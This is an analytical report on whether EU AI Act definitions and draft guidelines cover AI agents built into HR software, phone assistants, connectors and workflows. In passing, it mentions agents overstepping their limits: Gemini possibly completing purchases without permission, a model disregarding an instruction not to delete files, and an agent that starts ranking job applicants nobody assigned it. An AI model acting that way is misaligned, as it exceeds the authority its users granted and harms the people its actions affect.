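# How legal definitions of an AI system apply to agents built into ordinary software

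## What is an agent inside ordinary software, and what does a legal definition decide about it?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an agent can book a flight, while a chatbot only answers questions about it. Some agents are separate products, but many now come as features of programs people already use, such as recruiting software, a browser or a phone's operating system. An agent built into a program in this way is an agentic feature, and the program is its host software.

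The broadest law on AI is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which entered into force in 2024. Several US states also have laws on AI or on automated decisions. These laws define terms such as "AI system" and "automated decision", as well as the companies responsible for them. Their drafters mostly had standalone products in mind, so whether a law covers an agent inside a recruiting program depends on how well its definitions fit that agent.

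### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The request goes first to a program around the AI model, which engineers call the harness. The harness builds the model's input from the employee's words, standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, a list of the available tools, and anything relevant the agent has stored from earlier work. The model only turns this input into an output, usually text. If the output amounts to "transcribe the first photo", the harness runs the photo transcription tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again.

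Over successive rounds, the agent extracts the amount and vendor for each expense, picks a category and files the expense through the company's expense system. Suppose that system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and nobody wrote a step for this. The model may next output a question to the employee about whether the agent should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again. If the employee agrees, the policy also goes into the model's input, and the loop continues until the claim is complete or something else needs an answer.

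Permissions determine which of these steps the agent can take without human approval. The harness might require the employee to confirm every submission, or flag any amount over a hundred dollars. The host software and its surroundings limit what the agent can do at all, since it can reach only the files and systems available there. As Anthropic points out, the same agent has access to different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

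The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. There are four levels of human involvement, from a person approving every action to a person merely observing. Action-space and autonomy can vary independently, so a rigid script with permission to delete a customer database can do far more damage than an agent that chooses its own methods in a sealed test environment.

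The model is the trained component that turns input into output. The system is what the user meets, and *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines it as the deployed bundle of model, harness and application. The program around the model affects what an agent can do. Liu cites an early demonstration on programming tasks in which the same model, GPT-3.5, scored 48.1% on its own and 95.1% inside a loop that let it work in several passes, enough to beat a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4.

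An AI system and the model it runs on often come from different companies. Bhatia (2026) reported in *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* that Apple's new Siri assistant relies on models powered by Google's Gemini. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU law regulates both the model and the system in an agent of this sort, and that the duties for each may fall on different firms.

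### Four examples

Four kinds of software, from a full agent down to a plain script, are enough to put any definition under strain.

A hiring assistant is an agentic feature in subscription HR software that reads applications, ranks applicants and emails them. One example is Workable Agent, which is part of Workable's recruiting software. An administrator at the employer can turn AI features on or off for the whole account, and a colleague with the right permissions then starts the agent on a particular job. The agent assesses each candidate against criteria the employer defines. A must-have criterion counts two points, a nice-to-have counts one, and a partial match counts half. The software converts the total into a score out of 100. Depending on its settings, the agent can also email candidates, chat with them to fill gaps in their profiles, move those who pass a score threshold to a later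 stage, and disqualify those who miss a criterion the employer marked as decisive.

No one has to approve these actions one at a time, but any human activity on a candidate's file, even a comment, stops the agent from taking further action on that candidate. A recruiter can reverse a disqualification but cannot recall an email. According to Workable's documentation, scoring is always on for jobs of this type and continues after someone has stopped the agent. If an employer switches on automatic disqualification late, it also applies to eligible candidates from the previous seven days.

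A connector is a plugin or interface that lets an agent read or change data in another program. Google offers one for its Calendar that contains no AI model of its own. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created for linking models to outside tools and data. Google's *MCP Reference* describes this type of server as a proxy that links an AI application to an outside service and translates the service's responses for it. According to Google's instructions, whoever runs the Google Cloud project turns the connector on by enabling the Calendar interface and creating a login client. A competing connector, described in Workato's *Google Calendar MCP server*, can create, update and delete calendar entries within the calendar's existing sharing permissions. Approval settings can be in the program that runs the agent instead of the connector. For example, a user of Anthropic's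 Claude can let it read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

The system assistant is an agent built into an operating system, and it operates other apps for the user. On certain Pixel and Samsung Galaxy phones, Google's Gemini does this through a beta feature called screen automation. The phone's owner chooses in the settings between "always allow", "ask every time" and "do not allow". If allowed, Gemini opens apps in a virtual phone in the background, where it can book a ride or fill a grocery cart. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, it aims to request confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address, and it may hand control back to the user for passwords and payments. Google also warns there that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and that users are responsible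 if it does. But Google's sales page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, promises that Gemini never spends the user's money or finalises a booking until the user has confirmed, so a regulator who read only that page would misjudge how much this agent can do alone.

On Windows, one person can turn on an agent that opens another person's files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview setting that is off by default. Only an administrator can enable it, and it then applies to every user of the device. Agents can then get read and write access to six common folders, including Documents and Pictures, though newer preview versions prompt the user for consent by default.

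The last type is the fixed workflow, an automation whose steps and conditions a person wrote. Workable offers these in the same product as its agent. An administrator picks a trigger (such as a candidate applying or a recruiter moving someone to the interview stage), a message template, a sender and a delay. From then on, the software sends the message without approval, although a hiring manager can cancel it during the delay. The workflow doesn't use a model. An employer who leaves a "thank you" workflow running alongside the agent will send each applicant three emails: the standard confirmation, the workflow's message and the agent's.

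A fixed workflow may also contain one step that calls a language model. In Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks, a person chooses the trigger, inserts a step that generates text from a prompt, and adds each later step by hand, as Microsoft's *Use a grounded prompt in a cloud flow* shows. The model may write the whole email, but that person has already decided what happens to it. A colleague reviews the text only if that person has added an approval step, and Microsoft's *Use your prompt in Power Automate* explains how to add one. Microsoft elsewhere calls such a step necessary for human oversight.

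Liu distinguishes a workflow, where the developer prescribes the order of steps, from an agent, where the model chooses it. Real products mix the two. In Workable Agent, AI assesses candidates, but a points formula and a threshold set by the employer determine who advances. IMDA observes that most agents in business are similar hybrids of fixed rules and autonomy.

### From definition to duty

An agent built into existing software may reach its users through an update, without a purchase, a separate name or a new contract. Workable gradually replaced an older feature, the Screening Assistant, with its agent, and gave customers on its paid recruiting plans 3,000 free credits to try it. Employers who want to keep ranking candidates have to convert their jobs to the new type. In *Meet Workable Agent*, Cronyn presents it as an advantage that the agent needs no integration or separate tool. Apple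 gave Siri, an assistant iPhone owners had known for years, the ability to take actions in apps in a beta version in September 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). When a company buys a new product, someone normally reads the contract and may ask which laws apply, but an update doesn't prompt that review. A person at the employer has to start Workable Agent before it rejects any applicants, but that person may be a recruiter who has noticed a new tab in a familiar program.

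A law imposes a duty on a company only if several conditions are met. The software must meet the law's definition of the thing it regulates, and the law must cover how the software is used, such as to screen job applicants. The company must also have a role to which the law attaches duties, such as making the software or using it. The duty might be to test the software, keep records or inform the applicant. If any condition is not met, that law requires nothing of the company, however much the agent does on its own.

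*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the EU Act, but that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what it is for. The Act divides these duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the system and the deployer, which is roughly the business that uses the system. Nannini and colleagues put recruitment agents that screen and rank applicants in the high-risk class. A phone assistant that orders groceries is just as clearly an AI system but has no obvious place in that class, even though the two agents may have much the same design. For Nannini and colleagues, the factors that matter are the field in which an agent works, the outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

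Gardhouse and colleagues also identify three assumptions behind the Act: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay about the same afterwards, and that the actors have clearly separate roles. Each assumption supports one of the tests. Without a boundary, it is unclear whether to apply the definition to the connector, the agent or the phone. If users keep finding new tasks for an agent, an answer about its use goes out of date. And where one company supplies the model, another the host software and a third the connector, lawyers may dispute which company has which role.

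Several US states have chosen automated decision laws, which apply when a computer makes or shapes a decision about a person, whatever technique it uses. These laws may well cover fixed workflows. For example, Workable lets employers automatically disqualify applicants based on their answers to an application form, and those applicants are rejected just as they would be if a model had scored them poorly.

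A definition can fail the first test by being under-inclusive or over-inclusive. It is under-inclusive if it leaves out software that acts autonomously. A law limited to generative AI models would have this fault because, as IMDA notes, software agents are an old idea, and some choose their actions with deterministic rules or other kinds of neural network. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers so many programs that the category no longer shows who is in control. For example, a definition that covers every program containing a language model puts a flow that drafts one paragraph for a person to approve in the same category as an agent that turns down applicants.

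There is a case for preferring a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow. Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU Act contains no legal definition of "agent", and they regard this as deliberate, because legislators do not have to rewrite a broad, technology-neutral definition whenever designs change. Later tests can then determine which systems carry the heavier duties. If a narrow definition leaves out an agent, the agent never reaches those tests, so they cannot correct the mistake. The argument is weaker if the later tests go by field of use, because autonomy, which distinguishes the agent from the flow, may then have no bearing on whether the heavier duties apply.

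One definition can also contain both errors at once. A law that applied to any program containing an AI model, with each program assessed separately, would cover the flow with its single drafting step. It would not cover the connector through which an agent deletes a week of someone's appointments, because the connector itself contains no model.

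## Does the EU definition of an AI system tell an agent from ordinary automation?

Under the EU AI Act, a program that uses a language model only to read the amount on an invoice is an AI system, and so is an agent that decides for itself how to handle the invoice. The test in Article 3(1), which defines "AI system", is whether software infers how to produce its outputs, not whether it chooses what to do next. The definition therefore separates agents from automations that follow only human-written rules, but not from automations that use a model for one small task.

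### Seven elements

Article 3(1) closely follows a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the EU definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, notes that a tool that is not an AI system falls outside much of the Act, including prohibitions that carry fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

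| Words of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | Software the element excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Any hardware and software, even quantum or biological computers | None |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Only what people operate entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Self-learning during use, which is optional | None |
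| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer coded, or that emerge from training data or use | Almost none |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Developers built the system with AI techniques | Rules that only people wrote, and several kinds of simple software |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories of output | Almost none |
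| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on objects, data or other software | Almost none |

In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada applied the definition's seven elements to a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of rheumatic disease from a questionnaire. The model clearly met four of them: it runs on a machine, has an objective, produces outputs and can influence its surroundings. But a rule-based spell checker, tax calculator or appointment scheduler would also meet those four.

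On the European Commission's reading, a spam filter meets the definition's autonomy requirement as easily as an agent that works through the night. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission's guidelines take this to exclude only systems designed to run with full manual involvement. A system is independent enough if a person types something in and it produces an output that nobody exactly specified. The guidelines refer at one point to a "reasonable" degree of independence but set no threshold.

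Villalobos-Quesada doubts that any software would fail the autonomy test, since all computer programs perform some operations automatically. It is also unclear whether to judge the autonomy of the whole system or of each operation. Poretschkin (2026) similarly concludes in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that conventional software has autonomy if autonomy just means automation. Under a stricter reading, software that only follows human-written rules would have no autonomy, because a person has already specified its output. But that reading is very close to the test for inference, so autonomy would still add little as a separate test.

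*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to the phrase "varying levels" on technical grounds, arguing that an agent's autonomy is a matter of structure, not degree, because an agent runs its model in a loop, whereas other software calls the model once. The paper is right that a program either has such a loop or doesn't, and Article 3(1) misses this distinction. But autonomy also varies by degree, because people give the loop different amounts of freedom, as the system assistant's permission settings show.

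Adaptiveness doesn't distinguish an agent from ordinary automation either, because the definition says only that an AI system "may" exhibit it. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's stored memories and its adjustments to feedback as adaptiveness, while recital 12 refers to self-learning that changes how a system behaves in use. Applying the definition doesn't require settling which is correct, since a system that never changes can still be an AI system.

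The elements on outputs and influence come closer to describing what agents do. The European Commission's guidelines use recruitment to distinguish a recommendation from a decision. Software makes a recommendation if it suggests a candidate for a person to evaluate, and a decision if it applies the suggestion automatically. Workable Agent makes a recommendation when it scores an applicant and a decision when it disqualifies one. But either kind of output satisfies Article 3(1), so the distinction doesn't affect whether the Act applies.

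Agents meet the part of the definition about influencing an environment, but so does much else. The guidelines count data flows and other software as virtual environments, and the Act requires only that outputs "can" influence them, so a program that fills in one database field meets this element. Nannini and colleagues argue, however, that this wording captures exactly what sets agents apart from models that only produce text.

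### Inference and its exceptions

The remaining condition is inference, which the European Commission calls indispensable. Engineers usually use the word to mean running a trained model on new data. The legal meaning also covers how developers built the system. They may have used machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to reach a goal, or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, as in early medical expert systems that drew conclusions from rules supplied by doctors. The Commission's guidelines list language models as an example of machine learning, so an agent that runs on one meets the condition.

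Recital 12 excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A fixed workflow with no model in it is therefore outside the definition, however many steps it has and however it affects people. Once someone adds a step that calls a language model, people no longer define all the rules, so this exclusion no longer applies.

The distinction is harder to draw where no model is involved, because an expert system also consists of rules that people wrote. An expert system seems to differ from a workflow in that it combines its rules to reach conclusions about new cases, whereas a workflow executes its rules in the order given. An approval process with several hundred interacting conditions could be hard to classify.

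The guidelines add four groups of software that fall outside the definition. One is basic data processing, which includes most fixed workflows. This software follows explicit instructions, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales but doesn't recommend what to promote.

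Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer quickly. The guidelines' example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position with a formula. They exclude it from the definition because it applies predefined rules and doesn't learn from data. That reason is odd, because the guidelines also accept expert systems, which don't learn from data either, and list "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques.

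The definition excludes simple prediction systems, even if they technically use machine learning. These systems perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average.

The remaining group consists of systems for improving mathematical optimisation. A weather service might use machine learning to approximate the physics of clouds so that an established forecasting model runs faster, and a satellite operator might use it to allocate bandwidth. The Commission excludes such systems from the definition because they improve the speed or efficiency of a calculation and do not adjust how a system makes decisions. It adds that long and settled use may indicate that a system only does basic data processing.

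### One invoice, three designs

Suppose a company uses software to pay its suppliers. Invoices arrive as electronic records with a field for the amount. The software pays invoices of €5,000 or less and sends larger ones to a manager. This workflow is not an AI system, because people wrote every rule it follows. Yet it has an explicit objective, acts with nobody watching, makes decisions and moves money out of a bank account. Inference is the only required element it clearly lacks.

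Some suppliers then start sending PDFs, so the company adds a language model that reads each one and returns the amount, and leaves the €5,000 rule unchanged. This workflow is an AI system because the model was built with machine learning, it estimates a value the software didn't have, and that estimate determines whether the company pays straight away.

Finally, the company replaces the workflow with an invoice agent. It gives a model the goal of settling the month's invoices and tools for searching the mailbox, looking up purchase orders, writing to suppliers and making payments. If an invoice is for €5,200 but the purchase order is for €4,800, the agent might query the difference with the supplier, pay the lower sum or ask a manager. Nobody wrote a step for this case. The agent is also an AI system, on the same grounds as the reading workflow.

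Poretschkin's framework for checking these answers has five levels of inference, based on how far data shaped the way a system turns inputs into outputs. Hard-coded rules are at level 0, which is certainly not AI under the Act. Language models are at level 4, which certainly has the capacity to infer. A whole system takes the level of its highest-level component.

| | Rule-only workflow | Reading workflow | Invoice agent |
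|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the model | No model | Extracts the amount | Chooses the next action |
| Source of the sequence of steps | The person who built the workflow | The person who built the workflow | The model, within its permissions |
| Possible results | Payment or referral to a manager | Payment or referral to a manager | Whatever its tools allow |
| Inference level (Poretschkin) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
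| AI system under Article 3(1) | No | Yes | Yes |

The definition thus distinguishes the rule-only workflow from the reading workflow, although both have the same two possible results. It does not distinguish the reading workflow from the agent, which is the only one of the three that chooses its own actions.

One reason to cover the reading workflow is that the model could misread €9,400 as €940, and the company would then pay a large bill that a manager should have seen. But the company knows in advance everything the workflow can do, and a check on that one number would catch the mistake. No single check would catch every mistake an agent could make, because the agent can also write to the wrong supplier or pay the same invoice twice by different routes.

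The company might argue that only the extraction step is an AI system and the rest of the workflow is ordinary software. Whether that argument holds depends on where one system ends and another begins, which Article 3(1) does not define. Poretschkin argues for assessing the complete workflow, because a component that has no legal significance on its own may still affect the final output.

A more basic objection is that it shouldn't matter who or what chose the steps if the result is the same payment. Nannini and colleagues come close to this view. Their example finance agent extracts data from PDFs, checks them against purchase orders, routes invoices for approval and triggers payment. A workflow with fixed steps could do the same, using a model only for the extraction. They advise providers to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions rather than worry about architecture.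 The reading workflow is already such an inventory. For the invoice agent, the company can list the tools, but not every order in which the agent will use them or every message it will write. Architecture therefore still affects how much a company can know about its software beforehand.

### The Commission's answer on agents

In September 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents. He pointed to the risks of autonomous operation and to rapid releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as Bertuzzi reported in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied with "preliminary observations". According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025), Lagodinsky then asked for clarification and warned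 that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

The European Commission has since set out its position in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, on the AI Act Service Desk, its help site for the Act. It does not treat agents as a separate category, and it considers the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (a model that can do many different tasks) "sufficient to cover AI agents". It reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, and that a model with an interface is an AI system. It says it can't be more precise than "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different things. It calls these views "only preliminary at this stage".

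The Commission is right about agents that run on language models, such as the hiring assistant and the system assistant, but its answer is weaker for other agents. IMDA observed that some software agents choose their actions with deterministic rules. Such an agent contains no general-purpose model, so it is an AI system only if its rules amount to a logic- or knowledge-based approach rather than a classical heuristic. That distinction is the hardest one to draw under the guidelines.

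Lagodinsky's warning is mostly unfounded if it means that agents will escape the Act altogether. But if it means that the definition does not take autonomous action into account, the Commission's answer confirms it. An interface is enough to turn a model into a system. Chatbots have interfaces too, so covering agents does not show that the definition can distinguish them from anything else.

Autonomy does matter elsewhere in the Act. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which gives the model's provider extra duties. The guidelines also advise providers to consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight. But the same model may run both the reading workflow and the invoice agent, and the systemic-risk label applies to the model whichever of the two a company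 builds.

### The civil liberties objection

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, criticised the guidelines on 7 February 2025, the day after they first came out. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) mainly concerns simple statistical models, especially logistic regression, rather than agents. Logistic regression adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The guidelines mention it in the passage that excludes systems for improving optimisation. ICCL argues that the exclusion applies only in that context, and that a logistic regression used to make decisions about people, such as whether they qualify for public benefits, is still an AI system.

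ICCL also finds that the guidelines contradict recital 12. The recital states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but the guidelines describe some models as able to infer without going beyond such processing. Finally, ICCL calls the reasons for the exclusions "bizarre", because a technique's age and modest performance do not affect whether it infers.

The contradiction is real, and Poretschkin noticed it independently. The Commission might reply that it meant inference in a narrow sense, but recital 12 makes no such distinction. The complaint about age is also sound. If long use counted against classifying software as an AI system, a program could drop out of the definition over the years even if its code never changed.

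ICCL is less convincing when it treats the status of logistic regression as settled. Villalobos-Quesada agrees that the Commission probably meant to exclude only tools that speed up the calculation of regressions. Poretschkin accepts that reading as possible, but also accepts another, under which a model is not AI if people fix its structure and only its numerical weights come from data. The drafting history doesn't decide the matter, because an earlier compromise text named logistic regression as a machine learning technique and the final Act does not.

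Poretschkin built two credit scorecards using logistic regression and the same data on 150,000 borrowers. An algorithm chose the income bands and selected the factors for one scorecard, while people did this by hand for the other. The two were almost equally good at ranking borrowers by risk, with scores of 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the algorithm's scorecard is at level 3, which has the capacity to infer, and the handmade one is at level 1, where nobody can say whether a system has that capacity.

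The same problem can arise with the €5,000 rule. The workflow is at level 0 if a finance director picked the figure, but Poretschkin's framework would put it at about level 2, which is also disputed, if a program picked the figure by analysing past invoices. The software that runs each day is identical in both cases. In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn that companies could exploit this by putting the results of machine learning into a system that looks rule-based. They propose identifying AI systems by "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity. This test might also separate the invoice agent from the reading workflow, because the workflow's builder still controls what happens after the model produces its output.

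None of ICCL's criticisms casts doubt on whether language-model agents count as AI systems, because language models are far from the disputed levels. The criticisms matter more for fixed workflows. For example, the guidelines don't settle whether the Act applies to an HR program that rejects every applicant whose regression score is below 60.

### No revision and no ruling

The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025 and kept the passages that ICCL had quoted. In September 2026, Villalobos-Quesada still used that version and called for clearer guidance. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change Article 3(1). Its changes to the Act's definitions concern safety components and company size.

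The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 3(1). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies two pending references, C-806/24 and C-245/25, as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both ask about Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Smith thinks neither can succeed on that basis yet.

The EU's top court could still address the definition in Case C-245/25, which arises from a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers. An expert in the dispute relied on software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Bulgarian court asks whether a high-risk AI system can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", according to EU Law Radar's *Case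 C-245/25, DZI*. If the program only automates a calculation, the EU judges may have to decide whether it is an AI system at all. But they could easily avoid the question, because the high-risk category at issue covers systems that assist a judicial authority, and on a literal reading an expert is not one.

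## Where does one AI system end when an agent works through plugins and other programs?

Article 3(1) contains no test for where an AI system ends, and the Act's preamble sets only a minimum. Under recital 97, an AI model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act leaves open whether the system in a hiring assistant includes the calendar it writes to, the HR program it runs in or another company's agent that it consults.

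The boundary matters because the provider of a high-risk system must assess, document and monitor all of it. If the system is only the agentic feature, the vendor must examine the model, the harness and the tools that come with them. If it is the host software, the vendor must also examine the payroll screens, although they play no part in choosing applicants. If it is the whole arrangement, including plugins and other programs, the vendor may have to examine software that other companies built and can change.

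*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, accepts that an AI system can be one component of a larger program that is not itself AI, and that the component's contribution to the program's purpose can range from negligible to decisive. This counts against treating the host software as the regulated object by default. Article 3(1) also helps to locate the boundary, because it distinguishes a system from the "environments" that its outputs influence. On a sensible reading, the system includes whatever helps to produce the agent's outputs, but not what the agent merely acts on. That would exclude the payroll screens, but another agent whose findings change an applicant's score is harder to leave out.

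### Four companies and one rejected applicant

Vendor A sells HR software with a hiring assistant. The assistant runs on company B's language model and books interviews through company C's calendar connector, which has no model of its own. For applicants near the top of the ranking, the assistant also calls a separate product, company D's background-check agent, which finds records of degrees and past jobs and files them under headings. One applicant's CV gives 2024 as the end of a job, but the record gives 2022. A's assistant lowers the applicant's score and emails a rejection.

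| Part | Counted separately | Under the Commission's draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's hiring assistant | AI system | Part of one high-risk AI system |
| B's language model | General-purpose AI model | Component of that system, with separate rules for the model |
| C's calendar connector | Ordinary software | Unclear |
| D's background-check agent | AI system | Part of the same high-risk system |
| Number of AI systems | Two | One |

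If the two AI systems are counted separately, they may fall into different classes. A's assistant is high-risk because it ranks applicants. D's agent might avoid that class through Article 6(3), which exempts an otherwise high-risk system if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for someone else's assessment. D can argue that its agent qualifies because it only finds and files records. That argument would fail if the agent rated applicants' reliability, because the exemption does not cover profiling.

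Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in the chapter on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), covers AI systems that form part of a more complex one. The Commission would classify them as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". D's records led to the rejection, so A's assistant and D's agent would count as one high-risk system, and D's exemption would no longer apply. The rule expressly extends to agents that work through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

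The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026 and still called them a draft on its help site in late October. A final version would not be binding either.

The rule would stop a vendor from avoiding the high-risk classification by splitting its software into modules. A could split its assistant into one module that turns CVs into tables, another that looks up qualifications and a third that sorts the results. Each module might count as procedural or preparatory on its own, but together they would produce a shortlist. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, welcomes the rule for this reason and thinks it is particularly helpful for agents, which often spread their functions over several modules.

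In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the software industry group BSA objects that the rule would make D the developer of a high-risk system because of a decision by A, which D does not control and may not know about. BSA would leave responsibility with the company that puts a low-risk component to a high-risk use, as Article 25 already provides. This argument is persuasive for a general records-search tool that A connects without telling its maker, but weaker for D, which sells background checks and can guess how recruiters use them.

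The Commission could answer much of the objection by separating the question of whether the combination is high-risk from the question of which company is responsible for it. Paragraph 75 is about whether the combination is high-risk, but by removing D's exemption, it also settles part of the question of responsibility.

BSA also complains that "material influence" has no reliable limit and could extend to a whole business process or platform. But the phrase "individual decision" sets some limit. For example, an AI feature that writes A's job adverts affects who applies but does not contribute to the decision on any one applicant.

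Paragraph 90 of the draft goes further than paragraph 75, perhaps by accident. It withdraws the exemption where joint outputs materially influence a decision, and also where a system is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the second condition would remove the exemption from any AI module that an agent uses, even one that converts scanned CVs into text and has no effect on the result. This conflicts with paragraph 76, which preserves the exemption for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed the decision. Paragraph 90 needs correcting in any case, because it refers to paragraph 72, which is about the assessment of natural persons rather than combined systems.

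### Tools chosen while the agent runs

The draft rule works best when the arrangement exists before the system is sold. Under paragraph 78, a provider must assess a system's intended use before putting it on the market, and A can do so if it has built in the link to D's agent. But A's assistant might instead search an online directory whenever it needs a tool. It could call D's agent for one applicant, a competitor's for the next and neither for a third. If the rule were applied literally, each applicant would face a different combined system, and A could not have assessed any of them in advance.

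One solution is to draw the boundary around everything the assistant has permission to call. This boundary is stable if A keeps a fixed list. It also fits the view of Nannini and colleagues that choosing from a documented and tested catalogue of tools is part of an agent's normal operation. But with an open directory, the boundary would include products that did not exist when A made its assessment.

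A boundary around the tools the assistant actually called would be accurate, but A could draw it only from the logs, after the applicant had received the rejection. A provider that wants a definite boundary in advance therefore has to restrict which tools the agent can choose, and paragraph 75 does not require this restriction.

The draft also relies on intended purpose, but an agent can act outside the purpose intended for it. Schnurr considers a general-purpose agent that has access to a company's systems and enters a high-risk field while pursuing a broader goal. For example, an employee might ask it to clear a backlog in the HR inbox, and it might start ranking applicants by promise, although nobody had put it into service for recruitment. In Schnurr's view, the Act's rule on changing a system's purpose suits deliberate decisions but is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's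 own behaviour. Paragraph 75 has the same weakness, because linked actions count only if they serve a purpose that someone intended.

### The connector and the apps that never agreed

C's connector contains no model, so it is not an AI system. It is unclear whether the connector belongs to the combined system. Paragraph 75 first refers to "several AI systems", which would leave the connector out, but then refers to "components" and "modules", which could include it.

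A's assistant is high-risk with or without the connector, but where the system ends considerably affects what A examines. Nannini and colleagues argue that developers must enforce an agent's limits in the interfaces it uses, because a model can disregard an instruction not to delete files. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have an interface that can read messages but cannot send or delete them. If A leaves the connector out of its assessment, it omits the part that determines whether the assistant can only see when recruiters are free or can also delete their meetings.

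The connector is better seen as a component of A's system if A supplies or specifies it, which makes C a component supplier with its own distinct duties. The calendar it connects to remains part of the environment. The boundary is much less certain if an employer later adds a connector that A has never seen, even though the assistant gains the same new capabilities.

The system assistant can use an app without a connector. When Gemini books a ride, it operates the ride app much as the phone's owner would, and the app's maker need not have agreed to this or supplied anything for it. It would be odd to call the app a component of Google's AI system, since its maker had no part in combining the two and can redesign the app at any time. The app is part of the agent's environment, like a web page that the agent reads.

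That answer works less well when the app also contains AI. Suppose a restaurant owner tells a system assistant to find a waiter. The assistant opens a recruitment app, reads the match scores produced by the app's own model and messages the three highest scorers. The joint outputs of two AI systems have now influenced decisions about individuals, as the draft's rule describes. But the draft also requires an intended high-risk purpose, and neither company designed the two products to work together. The recruitment app is probably high-risk by itself. The draft does not make clear whether the assistant has become part of the same system, although the effect on the applicants is much the same as if one vendor had sold both products.

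### Updates to a product already sold

Even when an AI system's boundary is clear at the time of sale, it can change afterward. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment.

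The legal effect of an update that adds an agentic feature depends on what the product was before. An HR program that ran only rule-based workflows was not an AI system, so the update puts a new AI system on the market rather than modifying an existing one. If the product was already a high-risk screening tool, the update may well be a substantial modification, and Schnurr gives the addition of outside tools and greater autonomy as an example. A general chat assistant that was never high-risk has no conformity assessment against which to judge the change. Making it an agent triggers the high-risk rules only if its intended purpose becomes a high-risk one.

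Less dramatic changes are harder to judge. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is uncertain if the retailer only lowers the shortlist threshold in the vendor's settings, or if the vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Much depends on what the vendor anticipated in its first assessment, so vendors have a reason to define that assessment broadly.

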